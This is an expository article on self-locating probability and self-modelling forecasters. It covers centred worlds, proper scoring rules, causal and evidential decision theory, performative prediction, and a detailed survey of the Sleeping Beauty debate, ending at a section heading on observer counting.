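# Self-locating probability and forecasting by agents that model their own future states

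## Background: a forecaster that is part of what it forecasts

Self-locating probability is the area of probability theory and philosophy that studies an agent's uncertainty about who it is, where it is, and what time it is. The subject matters most when an agent's forecast covers the agent itself. A self-modelling forecaster is an agent of this kind whose model of the world includes itself, its later states and its own forecasts.

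An ordinary forecast does not need to account for the forecaster. A meteorologist who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain for Wednesday knows that today is Tuesday, remembers Monday, and has no copy of herself working from the same chart. Her forecast may lead people to carry umbrellas, but it does not affect the weather. The situation is different for a program that estimates each morning how likely a certain bridge is to jam at five o'clock. Its operators may run several copies at once, or restart it from a saved state that has no record of earlier runs. Drivers read the estimate and change their route, so the traffic at five depends partly on the estimate published at eight.

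*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) draws a similar contrast between two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of it in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the environment she acts on and is too small to store a full model of it. The environment may contain copies of her, and her own future action is one of the facts about it that she is trying to understand. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the best current theories of rational agency mostly assume an agent like Alexei.

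### Credence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Credences obey the probability axioms, so the credences in a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

One argument for the axioms uses bets. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an agent has credence 0.75 in some proposition and 0.30 in its negation, and will buy any bet at the price her credence makes fair. She pays 75 dollars for a ticket worth 100 if the proposition is true and 30 dollars for a ticket worth 100 if it is false. She has spent 105 dollars and will collect 100 either way, so she is certain to lose 5 dollars. Critics object that this loss gives her a practical reason to change her credences, whereas the axioms are supposed to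 be about good belief.

Conditionalization is the rule for learning. When an agent learns E and nothing more, its new credence in any proposition A should equal its old credence in A given E:

$$Cr_{new}(A) = Cr_{old}(A \mid E) = \frac{Cr_{old}(A \text{ and } E)}{Cr_{old}(E)}$$

Suppose the meteorologist starts with credence 0.3 in a falling barometer and rain, 0.2 in a falling barometer and a dry day, 0.1 in a steady barometer and rain, and 0.4 in a steady barometer and a dry day. Her credence in rain is therefore 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. She then sees that the barometer is falling. She sets both "steady" possibilities to zero and scales up the other two until they sum to 1, which raises her credence in rain to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The rule keeps the ratio between the two remaining possibilities at three to two, because evidence that both predict equally well gives no reason to shift credence from one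 to the other.

The probability axioms and conditionalization do not determine an agent's initial credences. Subjective Bayesians accept any consistent starting point, while objective Bayesians add further requirements. The best known is the principle of indifference, which requires an agent to spread credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. This principle is contested even for dice and urns, but it becomes very tempting when the possibilities are being one or the other of two indistinguishable copies of oneself.

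### Centred worlds

The possibilities in the barometer example are ways the world might be. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that an agent could know exactly which of these is actual and still not know which individual in that world it is. In his example, reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), two gods inhabit one world. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other sits on the coldest mountain and throws thunderbolts. Each knows every fact about the world, but neither knows which of the two gods he is.

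The example is deliberately odd, but the kind of belief missing from it is ordinary. In the same year, John Perry described a professor who knows that the department meeting starts at noon but sits motionless in his office as noon arrives. He then gets up because he has come to believe that the meeting starts now, though he has learned nothing new about what time it starts.

Lewis's remedy was to use finer possibilities, called centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with a time and an individual, which mark "now" and "me". The two gods' world yields two centred worlds at any given moment, one centred on the manna-thrower and one on the thunderbolt-thrower. A god who has no idea which he is divides his credence between them. A self-locating credence is a credence of this kind, about who, where or when one is.

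Some philosophers think this apparatus is unnecessary. Perry kept ordinary propositions as the objects of belief and attributed the difference to the mental state by which a person believes them. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went further in 2013. When my trousers catch fire and a friend and I both notice, I roll on the ground and he does not. Defenders of self-locating belief explain the difference by a belief that only I have. Cappelen and Dever explain it by ability, since we both want me to roll but only I can directly make it happen. Defenders reply that ability may explain the last step of an action but hardly explains the planning that leads up to it, which in humans seems to be full of thoughts about oneself. Lewis first supposed that decision theory would need very little change to accommodate centred worlds. That proved optimistic, if only because conditionalization can never lower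 a certainty, and someone who is certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon should not stay certain of it as time passes.

### Superficial and pure uncertainty about one's location

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, distinguishes a harmless kind of uncertainty about one's position, which she calls superficial self-locating uncertainty, from a stranger kind. In her example of the harmless kind, she wakes without an alarm and does not know what time it is. She is in a sense uncertain about where she is in time, but in each possible world she wakes at exactly one time that morning, so waking at seven o'clock and waking at eight o'clock belong to different possible worlds. An outsider could also ask when Adlam woke, and answer from what is known about human sleep.

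Now suppose a machine makes two identical copies of a person and destroys the original. It gives the copy on the left blue hair and the copy on the right green hair, and everyone involved knows this in advance. Before looking in a mirror, each copy can ask, "Is my hair blue?" The correct answer is yes for the left copy and no for the right copy, though both are in the same world. This is pure self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which of several positions within a single world is one's own. An outsider who knows each copy's hair color has nothing left to be uncertain about, because no further physical process places "me" in one body or the other, whereas a biological process does determine when a sleeper wakes.

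The boundary is easy to cross by accident. Adlam adds that one of the two dyes stings the eyes, and that the copies do not know which. A copy who wakes with sore eyes is still unsure of her hair colour, but she can now describe herself without the word "I", as the copy with sore eyes. Her uncertainty has become superficial, because whether that copy has blue hair is an ordinary question about the world.

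The bridge program can be in either position. If it runs once, at a time it does not know, it can derive its credence about the hour from what is known about how its operators schedule it. If it runs on two machines at once with identical inputs, it cannot work out from a schedule which machine it is on. Nearly all everyday uncertainty about location is superficial, and Adlam suspects that people apply intuitions from everyday cases to cases of copying, where in her view consistency is the only constraint on which credences are right.

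### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, rain should fall on about 70 per cent of the days to which it gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts from the United States Weather Bureau, which he sorted into five classes by stated probability. It rained no more than half the time in any class, even the one with stated probabilities from 0.80 to 1.00. The forecasts carried information, but the forecaster's probability scale needed adjusting.

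Calibration alone is a weak test. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 0.3 every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Brier wanted a score that would also reward making that distinction and that forecasters could not exploit. Forecasters had learned to study the scoring system instead of the weather, and to announce something other than what they thought would happen.

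His solution was to penalize the squared distance between forecast and outcome. In its simplest form, for a single event, a forecaster who reports r pays (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not. Suppose she believes that the probability of rain is 0.7. Her expected penalty is

$$0.7(1-r)^2 + 0.3r^2 = (r-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

The right-hand side is smallest when she reports what she believes, r = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Reporting a more cautious 0.5 or an exaggerated 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30.

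This is less automatic than it looks. If the penalty were the plain distance, 1 − r when it rains and r when it does not, the same forecaster would expect to pay 0.7 − 0.4r. That falls all the way to r = 1, so she would announce certain rain while believing in a 30 per cent chance of a dry day. (Brier's own score adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every figure. On that scale ten actual forecasts scored 0.19, against 0.42 for saying 0.3 on each of the same ten occasions.)

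A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true credence, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write the condition for properness as S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q), where S(p, q) is the expected score of reporting p when one believes q. Brier's rule, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only if the report does not influence the outcome. The rain calculation assumed this when it held the weights 0.7 and 0.3 fixed while r varied. That assumption is reasonable for rain but doubtful for a bridge whose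 drivers read the forecast.

### Acts that cause an outcome and acts that are only evidence for it

Forecasts usually serve decisions, and a decision needs the probability of each relevant state of the world if the agent performs a given act. Two theories read that "if" differently. Write A for an act, S₁, S₂ and so on for the possible states, and U for the value of an act and a state together. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the state given the act:

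$$V_{EDT}(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\, U(A \text{ and } S_i)$$

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that the state would come about if the agent were to perform the act:

$$V_{CDT}(A) = \sum_i P(\text{if } A \text{ were done, } S_i \text{ would obtain})\, U(A \text{ and } S_i)$$

For a student deciding whether to study for an exam, causal and evidential reasoning agree, because studying raises the chance of passing and is therefore also evidence of passing. They differ when an act and a state are correlated but neither causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a simple example of such a correlation. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads on the next toss becomes more probable, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

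Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, turns this into a choice. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars. An opaque box holds a million dollars if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that she would take both. The prediction is made before she chooses. Suppose it is right nine times in ten, whichever way she chooses. On EDT, taking one box is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 dollars, and taking both is worth 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000. On CDT, her choice cannot change what the opaque box contains, so she uses the same probability that it is full for both acts. If that probability is one half, taking one box is worth 500,000 dollars and taking both is worth 501,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more at any other probability too. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer.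 Causal theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that even someone who finds the million would have had 1,000 dollars more by taking both.

Both sides can agree that a person who has just taken both boxes should expect the opaque one to be empty. They disagree about whether she should take that expectation into account while she is still choosing.

The problem takes a less contrived form when a program has copies. If two copies with the same history face the same decision, one copy's choice is excellent evidence of the other's, even though no signal passes between them. Whether each copy should deliberate as if it controlled both depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself", as Demski and Garrabrant put it.

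### Five ways of being involved in a forecast

The bridge program can be part of what it forecasts in five ways, and several may hold at once.

The forecaster may not know its own location. After a restart, it may be unable to tell whether it is Monday's run or Tuesday's, or which copy it is, and its estimate for five o'clock today depends on which day it is.

The forecaster can also forecast its own future beliefs. At eight it may expect that by noon, with more traffic data, it will assign a probability of 0.8 to a jam. Presumably it should then adopt that probability immediately, unless it also expects its operators to erase half the data at eleven.

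The program may also have to forecast its own future observations. Suppose the operators will copy it tonight onto two machines, one connected to a camera at the north end of the bridge and one to a camera at the south end. Each successor will observe one end. Even with this information, the program has no obvious probability to assign to the claim that it will observe the north end.

If the operators also let the forecaster close a lane, the chance of a jam depends on what it decides. A complete forecast would then include a credence about that decision before the forecaster has made it.

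Finally, the program's report can change the outcome it forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasting was impossible because an economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described. A forecast can make itself more or less likely to come true. A video service that predicts a visitor will like a film displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that predicts an empty road draws drivers to it, so the road fills. If the program announces a 90 per cent chance of a jam, enough drivers may avoid the bridge to keep it clear.

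## What to believe on waking without a memory: the Sleeping Beauty problem

A program that restarts without its records may not know whether it is on its Monday run or its Tuesday run. The problem is harder if a chance event decides whether there is a Tuesday run, and the program has to forecast the outcome of that event. Philosophers have argued about a version of this problem, with a sleeper instead of a program, for a quarter of a century.

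Researchers put a volunteer, Beauty, to sleep on Sunday night and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, put her back to sleep, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The Monday and Tuesday awakenings feel exactly alike, and Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

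Arnold Zuboff devised examples of this kind in unpublished work, and Robert Stalnaker gave the problem its name. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a version in 1997, gave reasons for two different answers, and declined to choose between them. Elga (2000) argued for one third in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, and David Lewis replied in 2001 with an argument for one half. Philosophers call the two camps thirders and halfers.

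Halfers argue that Beauty was certain on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake up, so she learns nothing new by waking and her credence in heads should stay at one half. Thirders argue that if the researchers ran the experiment a hundred times, about 50 awakenings would follow heads and 100 would follow tails, so her credence should be one third. Halfers can reply that the coin still lands heads in half of the experiments. Which answer the count supports depends on whether we count awakenings or experiments.

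### Three possibilities with equal credence

On waking, Beauty faces three possibilities: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. The two tails awakenings belong to the same possible world, so her doubt about which of them she is in is pure self-locating uncertainty. Elga's argument connects this doubt to her doubt about the coin, which is an ordinary doubt about the world.

If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would know that this was one of the two tails awakenings. They feel the same, and every fact about the world holds equally in both, so she should give them equal credence. Her current credences conditional on tails should match those she would have on learning tails, so she should already regard the two tails awakenings as equally likely. The argument relies on a very restricted principle of indifference, which covers only positions within one world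 that feel the same to the person in them. Most halfers accept this principle too, though Adlam, who holds that consistency is the only constraint in such cases, would not.

The argument then turns to Monday. The coin decides only what happens on Tuesday, so the researchers could just as well toss it on Monday evening, when Beauty is asleep again. Her credence on waking should not depend on which schedule they follow. Suppose, then, that they toss late, and that Beauty learns that it is Monday. She is now thinking about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, and her credence in heads should be one half. Again, this should match her earlier credence on the supposition that it is Monday:

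$$Cr(\text{heads} \mid \text{Monday}) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad Cr(\text{heads and Monday}) = Cr(\text{tails and Monday})$$

The three possibilities now have equal credences that sum to 1, so each has a credence of one third. The coin landed heads in only one of them, so the credence in heads is one third.

Elga concedes that this is a strange change of mind. Beauty has ruled out no possible world since Sunday, and the drug has not yet touched her on Monday morning. He explains the change by what the date has come to mean for her. If on Sunday she had wondered whether it was 1:01 or 1:02, the answer would have had no bearing on the coin. When she wakes, the date does bear on it. Her credence in heads is one half on the supposition that it is Monday and zero on the supposition that it is Tuesday, and her overall credence is the weighted average:

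$$Cr(\text{heads}) = \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0 = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Beauty could have predicted all of this on Sunday. That poses a problem for the reflection principle, which requires today's credence to equal the expected value of tomorrow's.

### A fair coin that nobody has tossed yet

Lewis argues that Beauty's credence in heads should still be one half when she wakes. It was one half on Sunday, and credences should change only in response to relevant evidence. On waking she learns nothing about the world, only that today is Monday or Tuesday, and Lewis holds that this is not relevant to how the coin landed.

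The weak point in Lewis's argument is his claim that Beauty's evidence on waking is irrelevant to how the coin landed. Titelbaum (2008) points out in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* that Lewis never says why he believes this. Lewis cannot use the natural defence, that purely self-locating evidence never bears on a question about the world, because his own answer implies that Beauty should change her credence in heads when she learns what day it is.

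Lewis agrees that the two tails awakenings are equally likely, so his Beauty gives one half to heads and Monday and one quarter to each tails awakening. If she then learns that it is Monday, she drops the Tuesday possibility and rescales the rest:

$$Cr(\text{heads} \mid \text{Monday}) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

She has changed her credence in heads because of a purely self-locating fact. If the researchers toss the coin late, she also now assigns a probability of two thirds to heads on a future fair toss that she cannot influence.

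This is awkward for anyone, especially Lewis, whose 1980 Principal Principle requires an agent who knows the chance of an outcome to adopt that chance as her credence, unless she has inadmissible evidence. Such evidence concerns how the chance process comes out rather than what the chances are. Lewis accepted the credence of two thirds and argued that the news that it is Monday is inadmissible, because it tells Beauty about the future, namely that she is not in it yet.

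This exception is hard to justify. Inadmissible evidence normally depends on the outcome in some way. For example, a guard who has seen whether the researchers booked the laboratory for Tuesday can tell Beauty something about the coin, because heads and tails lead to different bookings. But Beauty learns that it is Monday once in every run of the experiment, whichever way the coin lands. In a hundred runs she hears it a hundred times, and the coin then lands heads about fifty times. The two camps disagreed over whether to count runs or awakenings, but both counts give the same result here, so a Beauty who answered "two thirds" every Monday would be badly calibrated on either.

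The discrepancy grows with the number of awakenings. If tails leads to a hundred awakenings instead of two, Lewis's Beauty gives one half to heads and 1/200 to each tails awakening. When she learns that it is the first day, her credence in heads rises to 100/101, or about 99 per cent, even though the fair coin has not yet been tossed.

A thirder also departs from the known chance, since she gives heads on a fair coin a probability of one third. But she has a reason that any halfer can recognize, because it may be Tuesday, and if it is, the coin has already landed tails. If she supposes that it is Monday, her credence in heads equals the chance. So an agent can reasonably depart from a known chance that she cannot affect if she might be living after the outcome and her situation depends on it. She no longer has this reason once she knows that the toss is still to come and that nothing about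 its result has reached her.

### Why "it is now Sunday" breaks conditionalization

A proper updating rule would turn Beauty's Sunday credences into her Monday credences, but neither argument uses such a rule. One argument works backwards from what she would think if she learned the day or the outcome, and the other relies on a general idea about relevance. The usual updating rule, conditionalization, fails immediately in this case.

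On Sunday night Beauty is certain that it is Sunday, and conditionalizing on evidence she thinks possible cannot lower a credence of 1. On waking she learns that it is Monday or Tuesday, which she gave credence 0 on Sunday. Conditionalizing on that requires dividing by zero, so all her new credences are undefined.

Conditionalization can fail for beliefs about what time it is even without a memory-erasing drug. In *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, Meacham gives the example of a person watching an accurate clock change from 6:00 to 6:01. Conditionalization only rules possibilities out, but she must now accept that it is 6:01, a possibility she had ruled out a minute earlier.

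A minimal repair, which Meacham calls centred conditionalization, gives every centred world a fixed starting weight. At any moment the agent takes the centred worlds that fit her present evidence and scales their weights to sum to 1, so she can gain possibilities as well as lose them. Meacham reads both Lewis and Elga as using this rule, in which case their dispute is about the starting weights. If the three awakenings have equal weights, the probability of heads is one third. If the heads awakening has twice the weight of each tails awakening, it is one half. But the rule doesn't require the weights for 6:01 to resemble those for 6:00, so a person's opinions about everything else could change erratically from one minute to the next.

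Philosophers have since proposed many stricter rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups them by which of yesterday's credences the agent carries over to today.

### Shifting old credences to the new time

One family, which includes rules by Namjoong Kim and Wolfgang Schwarz, moves the old opinions along with the clock. On Kim's approach, a person's credence on Thursday that it rained yesterday should match her credence on Wednesday that it was raining that day. In its simplest form, for an agent who wakes and learns E, such a rule might read:

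$$Cr_{new}(A) = Cr_{old}(A \text{ at my next awakening} \mid E \text{ at my next awakening})$$

This works for the clock example if we replace "next awakening" with "next minute", because at 6:00 the clock-watcher was already certain that it would be 6:01 a minute later. It also supplies the missing continuity.

The simple rule works less well for Beauty. On Sunday night she assigns heads a probability of one half and is certain that her next awakening will be on Monday. Under the rule, she therefore wakes still assigning one half to heads and certain that it is Monday. That certainty is unjustified, because if the coin landed tails, the drug will return her to her Sunday state of mind before she wakes on Tuesday, and she will wrongly conclude by the same reasoning that it is Monday.

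The rule assumes that the agent knows how far to shift, but Beauty does not know this, so applying the rule here requires an additional instruction. One obvious addition is to keep the half that belongs to tails and divide it equally between Monday and Tuesday. This produces Lewis's distribution, which gives one half to heads and one quarter to each of the two tails days. Shifting alone does not justify this addition.

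### Updating only on facts about the world

Another family keeps self-locating evidence away from questions about the world. Joseph Halpern, building on work with Mark Tuttle, and Meacham independently arrived at nearly the same rule, which has two steps. The agent first conditionalizes her credences about which world is actual, using only what she has learned about the world. She then divides each world's credence among the positions in it that might be hers. (Stalnaker and Sarah Moss have variants in which facts about the world include facts about a particular day, such as whether it rains on *that* day.)

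A small example shows how this differs from centred conditionalization. Suppose there are two worlds, A and B, with two possible positions in each, and the agent has a credence of one quarter in every position. She then rules out one of the positions in A. Under centred conditionalization, her credence in each of the three remaining positions becomes one third, so her credence in A falls from one half to one third. Under the two-step rule, her credence in each world stays at one half because she has ruled out neither world, and her credence in the remaining position in A rises to one half.

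Waking rules out neither heads nor tails, so Beauty assigns each a probability of one half and divides the half for tails between Monday and Tuesday. Learning that it is Monday also rules out neither outcome, so she keeps heads at one half and assigns the whole half for tails to Monday. A person who gives these answers is called a double halfer.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, on learning that it is Monday |
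|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer (Lewis) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The double halfer's position is attractive because she never claims special knowledge of a toss still to come, and her credence in heads is the same on Sunday night, Monday morning and Monday evening. Its drawback is that she does not conditionalize when she learns the day, whereas Lewis's Beauty, who starts with the same credences, does (see the last two rows of the table).

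Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, reaches the same pair of answers and tries to explain the departure. He argues that on Monday evening Beauty has learned both that today is Monday and that someone has told her so today, and that there is no reason for her credence in heads conditional on both claims to exceed one half. Titelbaum finds this unconvincing, because in the version under discussion Beauty knows that the researchers will tell her the day at every awakening. The second claim therefore adds only that the moment of telling has passed, which is no more relevant to the coin than the passing of a few seconds.

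Titelbaum has a more damaging objection to the two-step rule itself, which is that it makes trivial details matter. Suppose that on each day there is an even chance that a fly buzzes into Beauty's room, independently of the coin and of the other day. She wakes and hears a fly. The fact about the world that she has learned is that a fly comes on at least one day when she is awake. The probability of this is 1/2 if the coin landed heads and 3/4 if it landed tails, because tails gives the fly two opportunities. Her new credence in heads is

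$$\frac{1/2 \times 1/2}{1/2 \times 1/2 + 1/2 \times 3/4} = 0.4$$

If she listens and hears no fly, the same calculation also gives 0.4. She can therefore predict that listening for a fly will lower her credence in heads, whatever she hears. As she notices more details, her credence falls further, towards one third. Human awakenings are never alike in every respect, so a double halfer who examined the room carefully would soon agree with the thirders almost exactly. Double halfers keep a distinct answer only when the awakenings match perfectly, which is unrealistic for a person but easy to arrange for two runs of one program on identical inputs.

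Vincent Conitzer gives a two-coin example in which the result is even harder to defend. The researchers toss two fair coins and wake Beauty on both days whatever happens, giving her the drug in between. They show her one coin on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Suppose she wakes and sees heads. Her credence that the two coins match should surely be one half, since the coin she cannot see is fair and she knows nothing about how it landed. On the two-step rule, however, she has learned only that at least one coin landed heads. That leaves heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads, all equally likely, and the coins match in only one of the three, so her credence in a match is one third. It would also be one third if she saw tails. Before she opens her eyes, then, her credence in a match is one half, but she knows it will fall to one third whichever side she sees.

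Double halfers could reply that their rule applies only when nothing distinguishes the awakenings. But then they have no rule for other cases, and the two-step procedure was appealing because it was general.

### Updating only on claims whose truth cannot change

Titelbaum's own rule avoids a division between self-locating beliefs and the rest. What breaks conditionalization, he argues, is that some certainties get lost. So he restricts it to cases where none do. If the agent is still certain at the later time of everything she was certain of at the earlier time, then

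$$Cr_{later}(A) = Cr_{earlier}(A \mid \text{everything she has become certain of})$$

If she has lost some certainties because time has passed, she must first translate each claim whose truth can change into one whose truth is fixed and which she is certain has the same truth value at that moment. She then conditionalizes using only the fixed claims, and translates the result back.

His example is Olga, who wakes to find her clock blinking 6 a.m. The blinking shows it reset during the night, but she is sure it is off by only a few hours. She goes back to sleep, and when she wakes again the clock reads 2 p.m. She cannot conditionalize on "the clock now reads 2 p.m.", because earlier she was certain that it did not. She can instead translate "now" as "the second time I wake". Her credence that it is now afternoon should equal her earlier credence that it would be afternoon when she woke the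 second time, given that the clock would then read 2 p.m.

Unlike Olga, Beauty has no fixed description on Monday morning that she is certain picks out today. She can't use "the first day I wake in this experiment", because for all she knows today is the second. Titelbaum gets around this problem in two ways.

One argument against Lewis compares Beauty's credence in heads on Sunday night, on Monday morning, and on Monday evening after she has learned the day. On Sunday night and Monday evening she knows exactly when it is, so she can restate any claim about "today" using the name of the day. Nothing she has learned in between bears on the coin, so her credence in heads must be the same at both times. Between Monday morning and Monday evening, the claim "today is Monday" keeps its truth value and she loses no certainties, so ordinary conditionalization applies. Learning that it is Monday raises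 her credence in heads, because it rules out the possibility that the coin landed tails and today is Tuesday. If her credence rises on Monday and ends where it stood on Sunday, it must have been lower on Monday morning. This refutes Lewis without relying on indifference or the link between chance and credence.

The other way is to give her a description of today. In a variant that Titelbaum calls Technicolor Beauty, a friend of hers rolls a fair die on Sunday night. If it lands odd, he leaves a red paper in her room on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday. If it lands even, he leaves the blue paper on Monday and the red one on Tuesday. Beauty wakes and sees red. She can now translate "today" as "the red-paper day", and the fact about the world that she has learned is that she wakes on the red-paper day. If the coin landed heads she wakes only on Monday, so the probability of this was one half.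 If it landed tails she wakes on both days, so it was certain. Hence

$$Cr(\text{heads}) = \frac{1/2 \times 1/2}{1/2 \times 1/2 + 1/2 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Seeing a blue paper leads to the same figure. This argument is stronger than the original one for one third because it needs no principle of indifference between Monday and Tuesday, and it uses the fairness of the coin and die only on Sunday, when nobody disputes it. It does assume that adding the paper does not change the right answer, and the best recent defence of one half disputes that assumption.

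Memory loss is also less important than the story suggests. Titelbaum notes that the researchers could skip the drug and, if the coin lands tails, make a perfect copy of Beauty and wake both at once in matching rooms. Each would then be unsure whether she was the original or the copy, just as Beauty in the original story is unsure what day it is, and the problem would have the same structure. Cases with many copies lead to general rules for weighting worlds by the observers in them.

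### A defence of one half from 2026

Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, tries to refute the main arguments for one third. A dispute about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics motivates the paper. On this interpretation, every outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. Some critics object that it gives one half for a quantum version of the problem, when the accepted answer for an ordinary coin is one third. Zhang replies that one half is right for both.

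The argument for one half uses Bayes' theorem. Beauty was certain to wake however the coin landed, so the probability of waking is 1 both overall and given heads, and her credence in heads stays at one half. To get one third, thirders need the probability of waking given heads to be two thirds of the overall probability of waking, which seems to imply that Beauty might never wake during the experiment if the coin lands heads.

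On one straightforward reading, Beauty's evidence is that she is awake today, which is more specific than that she wakes at some point, and the ratio is exactly two thirds. Walleghem (2024), in *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty*, approaches the problem through an outsider, Prince Probability, who updates his forecast on meeting her. Suppose such a visitor picks Monday or Tuesday at random. He finds her awake with probability 1/2 if the coin landed heads and with certainty if it landed tails, so with probability 3/4 overall. Dividing 1/2 by 3/4 gives the ratio of two thirds, so finding her awake lowers his credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. A halfer can object that the visitor might have found her asleep, whereas she could never have found herself asleep. That difference is real, but a Beauty who reasons like Lewis would still disagree with the visitor about the coin after sharing everything she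 knows with him.

Zhang's answer to the counting argument is reasonable but limited. If a game pays one dollar for heads and two for tails, about a third of the winnings over many tosses come from heads, but this doesn't mean that heads has a probability of one third. In a similar example from Berry Groisman, an experimenter puts one green ball in a box whenever a coin lands heads and two red balls whenever it lands tails. The probability that a given toss adds a green ball is one half, but the probability of later drawing a green ball from the box is one third. Groisman thinks Beauty's question is like asking about the draw, while Zhang thinks it is like asking about the toss. The example doesn't settle which of them is right, but neither of the careful arguments for one third relies on counting.

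Zhang develops Marc Burock's objection to Elga. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday evening, Beauty learns that it hasn't been tossed yet when she learns that it is Monday. In the original story, they toss it on Sunday, so she doesn't learn this. The late toss therefore gives her extra information, and she assigns a probability of one half to heads because of it. Zhang then imagines researchers who toss the coin on Sunday but look at it only to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday, and calculates that Beauty should assign two thirds to heads when she learns that it is Monday.

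That calculation starts from one half for heads and one quarter for each tails awakening. It confirms that a halfer who conditionalizes arrives at two thirds, which Lewis had already admitted, but gives a thirder no reason to start from those values. The concession about the late toss is a bigger problem. If Beauty's credence in heads on a late-toss Monday is one half, and the two tails awakenings are equally likely, then by conditionalization her credence in heads on waking is one third in that version. Zhang agrees that the two schedules have the same probability distribution. The halfer answer would then hold for Sunday tosses and fail for Monday ones, although in both cases the toss affects nothing until Monday night.

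A double halfer could escape by refusing to conditionalize on the day. Mikaël Cozic has proposed using a rule called imaging instead, which moves the credence of an excluded possibility to the nearest one still open. Here, the credence in tails and Tuesday moves to tails and Monday. Zhang rejects this, arguing that imaging suits real changes, such as taking balls out of a box, and that the coin does not change after Sunday.

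Zhang also compares thirders with the eighteenth-century mathematician d'Alembert, who put the chance of at least one head in two tosses at 2/3 instead of 3/4. D'Alembert had treated "heads", "tails then heads" and "tails then tails" as equally likely because there were three of them. The comparison does not fit Elga's argument, which derives the equal probabilities of the heads Monday and the tails Monday from the known chance of a fair toss instead of simply counting three awakenings.

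In objecting to Technicolor Beauty, Zhang accepts that Beauty's credence in heads should be one third given red and one third given blue, but denies that it must therefore be one third before she looks. That inference requires red and blue to exclude each other, but after tails Beauty sees both papers, one on each day. The probability that she sees a given colour at some point is 3/4, so the probabilities for the two colours sum to more than 1.

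This is correct about the claims "Beauty sees red at some point" and "Beauty sees blue at some point". But Titelbaum's reasoning concerns what Beauty is about to see, just after she wakes and before she looks at the paper. She is certain that she will now see either red or blue, and not both. Her credence in heads is one third on the supposition that she will now see red, and one third on the supposition that she will now see blue. Unlike the two earlier claims, these suppositions exclude each other, and they cover every possibility, so her credence before looking must also be one third. At that moment she is in the same position as the original Beauty, except that she knows about her friend's plan, which is not evidence about the coin.

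A halfer can still deny that seeing the paper should change Beauty's credence in heads, by changing what counts as the evidence. Darren Bradley argues that, given tails, today is equally likely to be either day, so Beauty should give only one half to seeing red. Red is then just as probable on heads as on tails, so her credence in heads stays at one half after she looks. But on Sunday her credence in heads, conditional on waking on the red-paper day, was one third, and she now knows that she has woken on that day. Bradley has to explain why she should disregard this, and he appeals to how the evidence was selected for her. Zhang mentions this route but prefers the argument from overlapping events, so on Zhang's view Beauty's credence in heads is one half before she looks at the paper and one third afterwards, whichever colour it is.

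## Counting observers: forecasts drawn from one's own existence

The Sleeping Beauty problem hardly changes if a machine copies Beauty instead of waking her twice, and there can then be as many copies as we like. We can also replace the coin with two theories about the future, one in which humanity soon dies out and one in which it fills the galaxy. If Beauty's waking is evidence about how the coin landed, your being alive, or being alive this early in history, may be evidence about which theory is true. There are two competing rules for weighing this evidence, and following either can make people nearly certain of things they seem to have no way of knowing.

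### Two ways to weight a world

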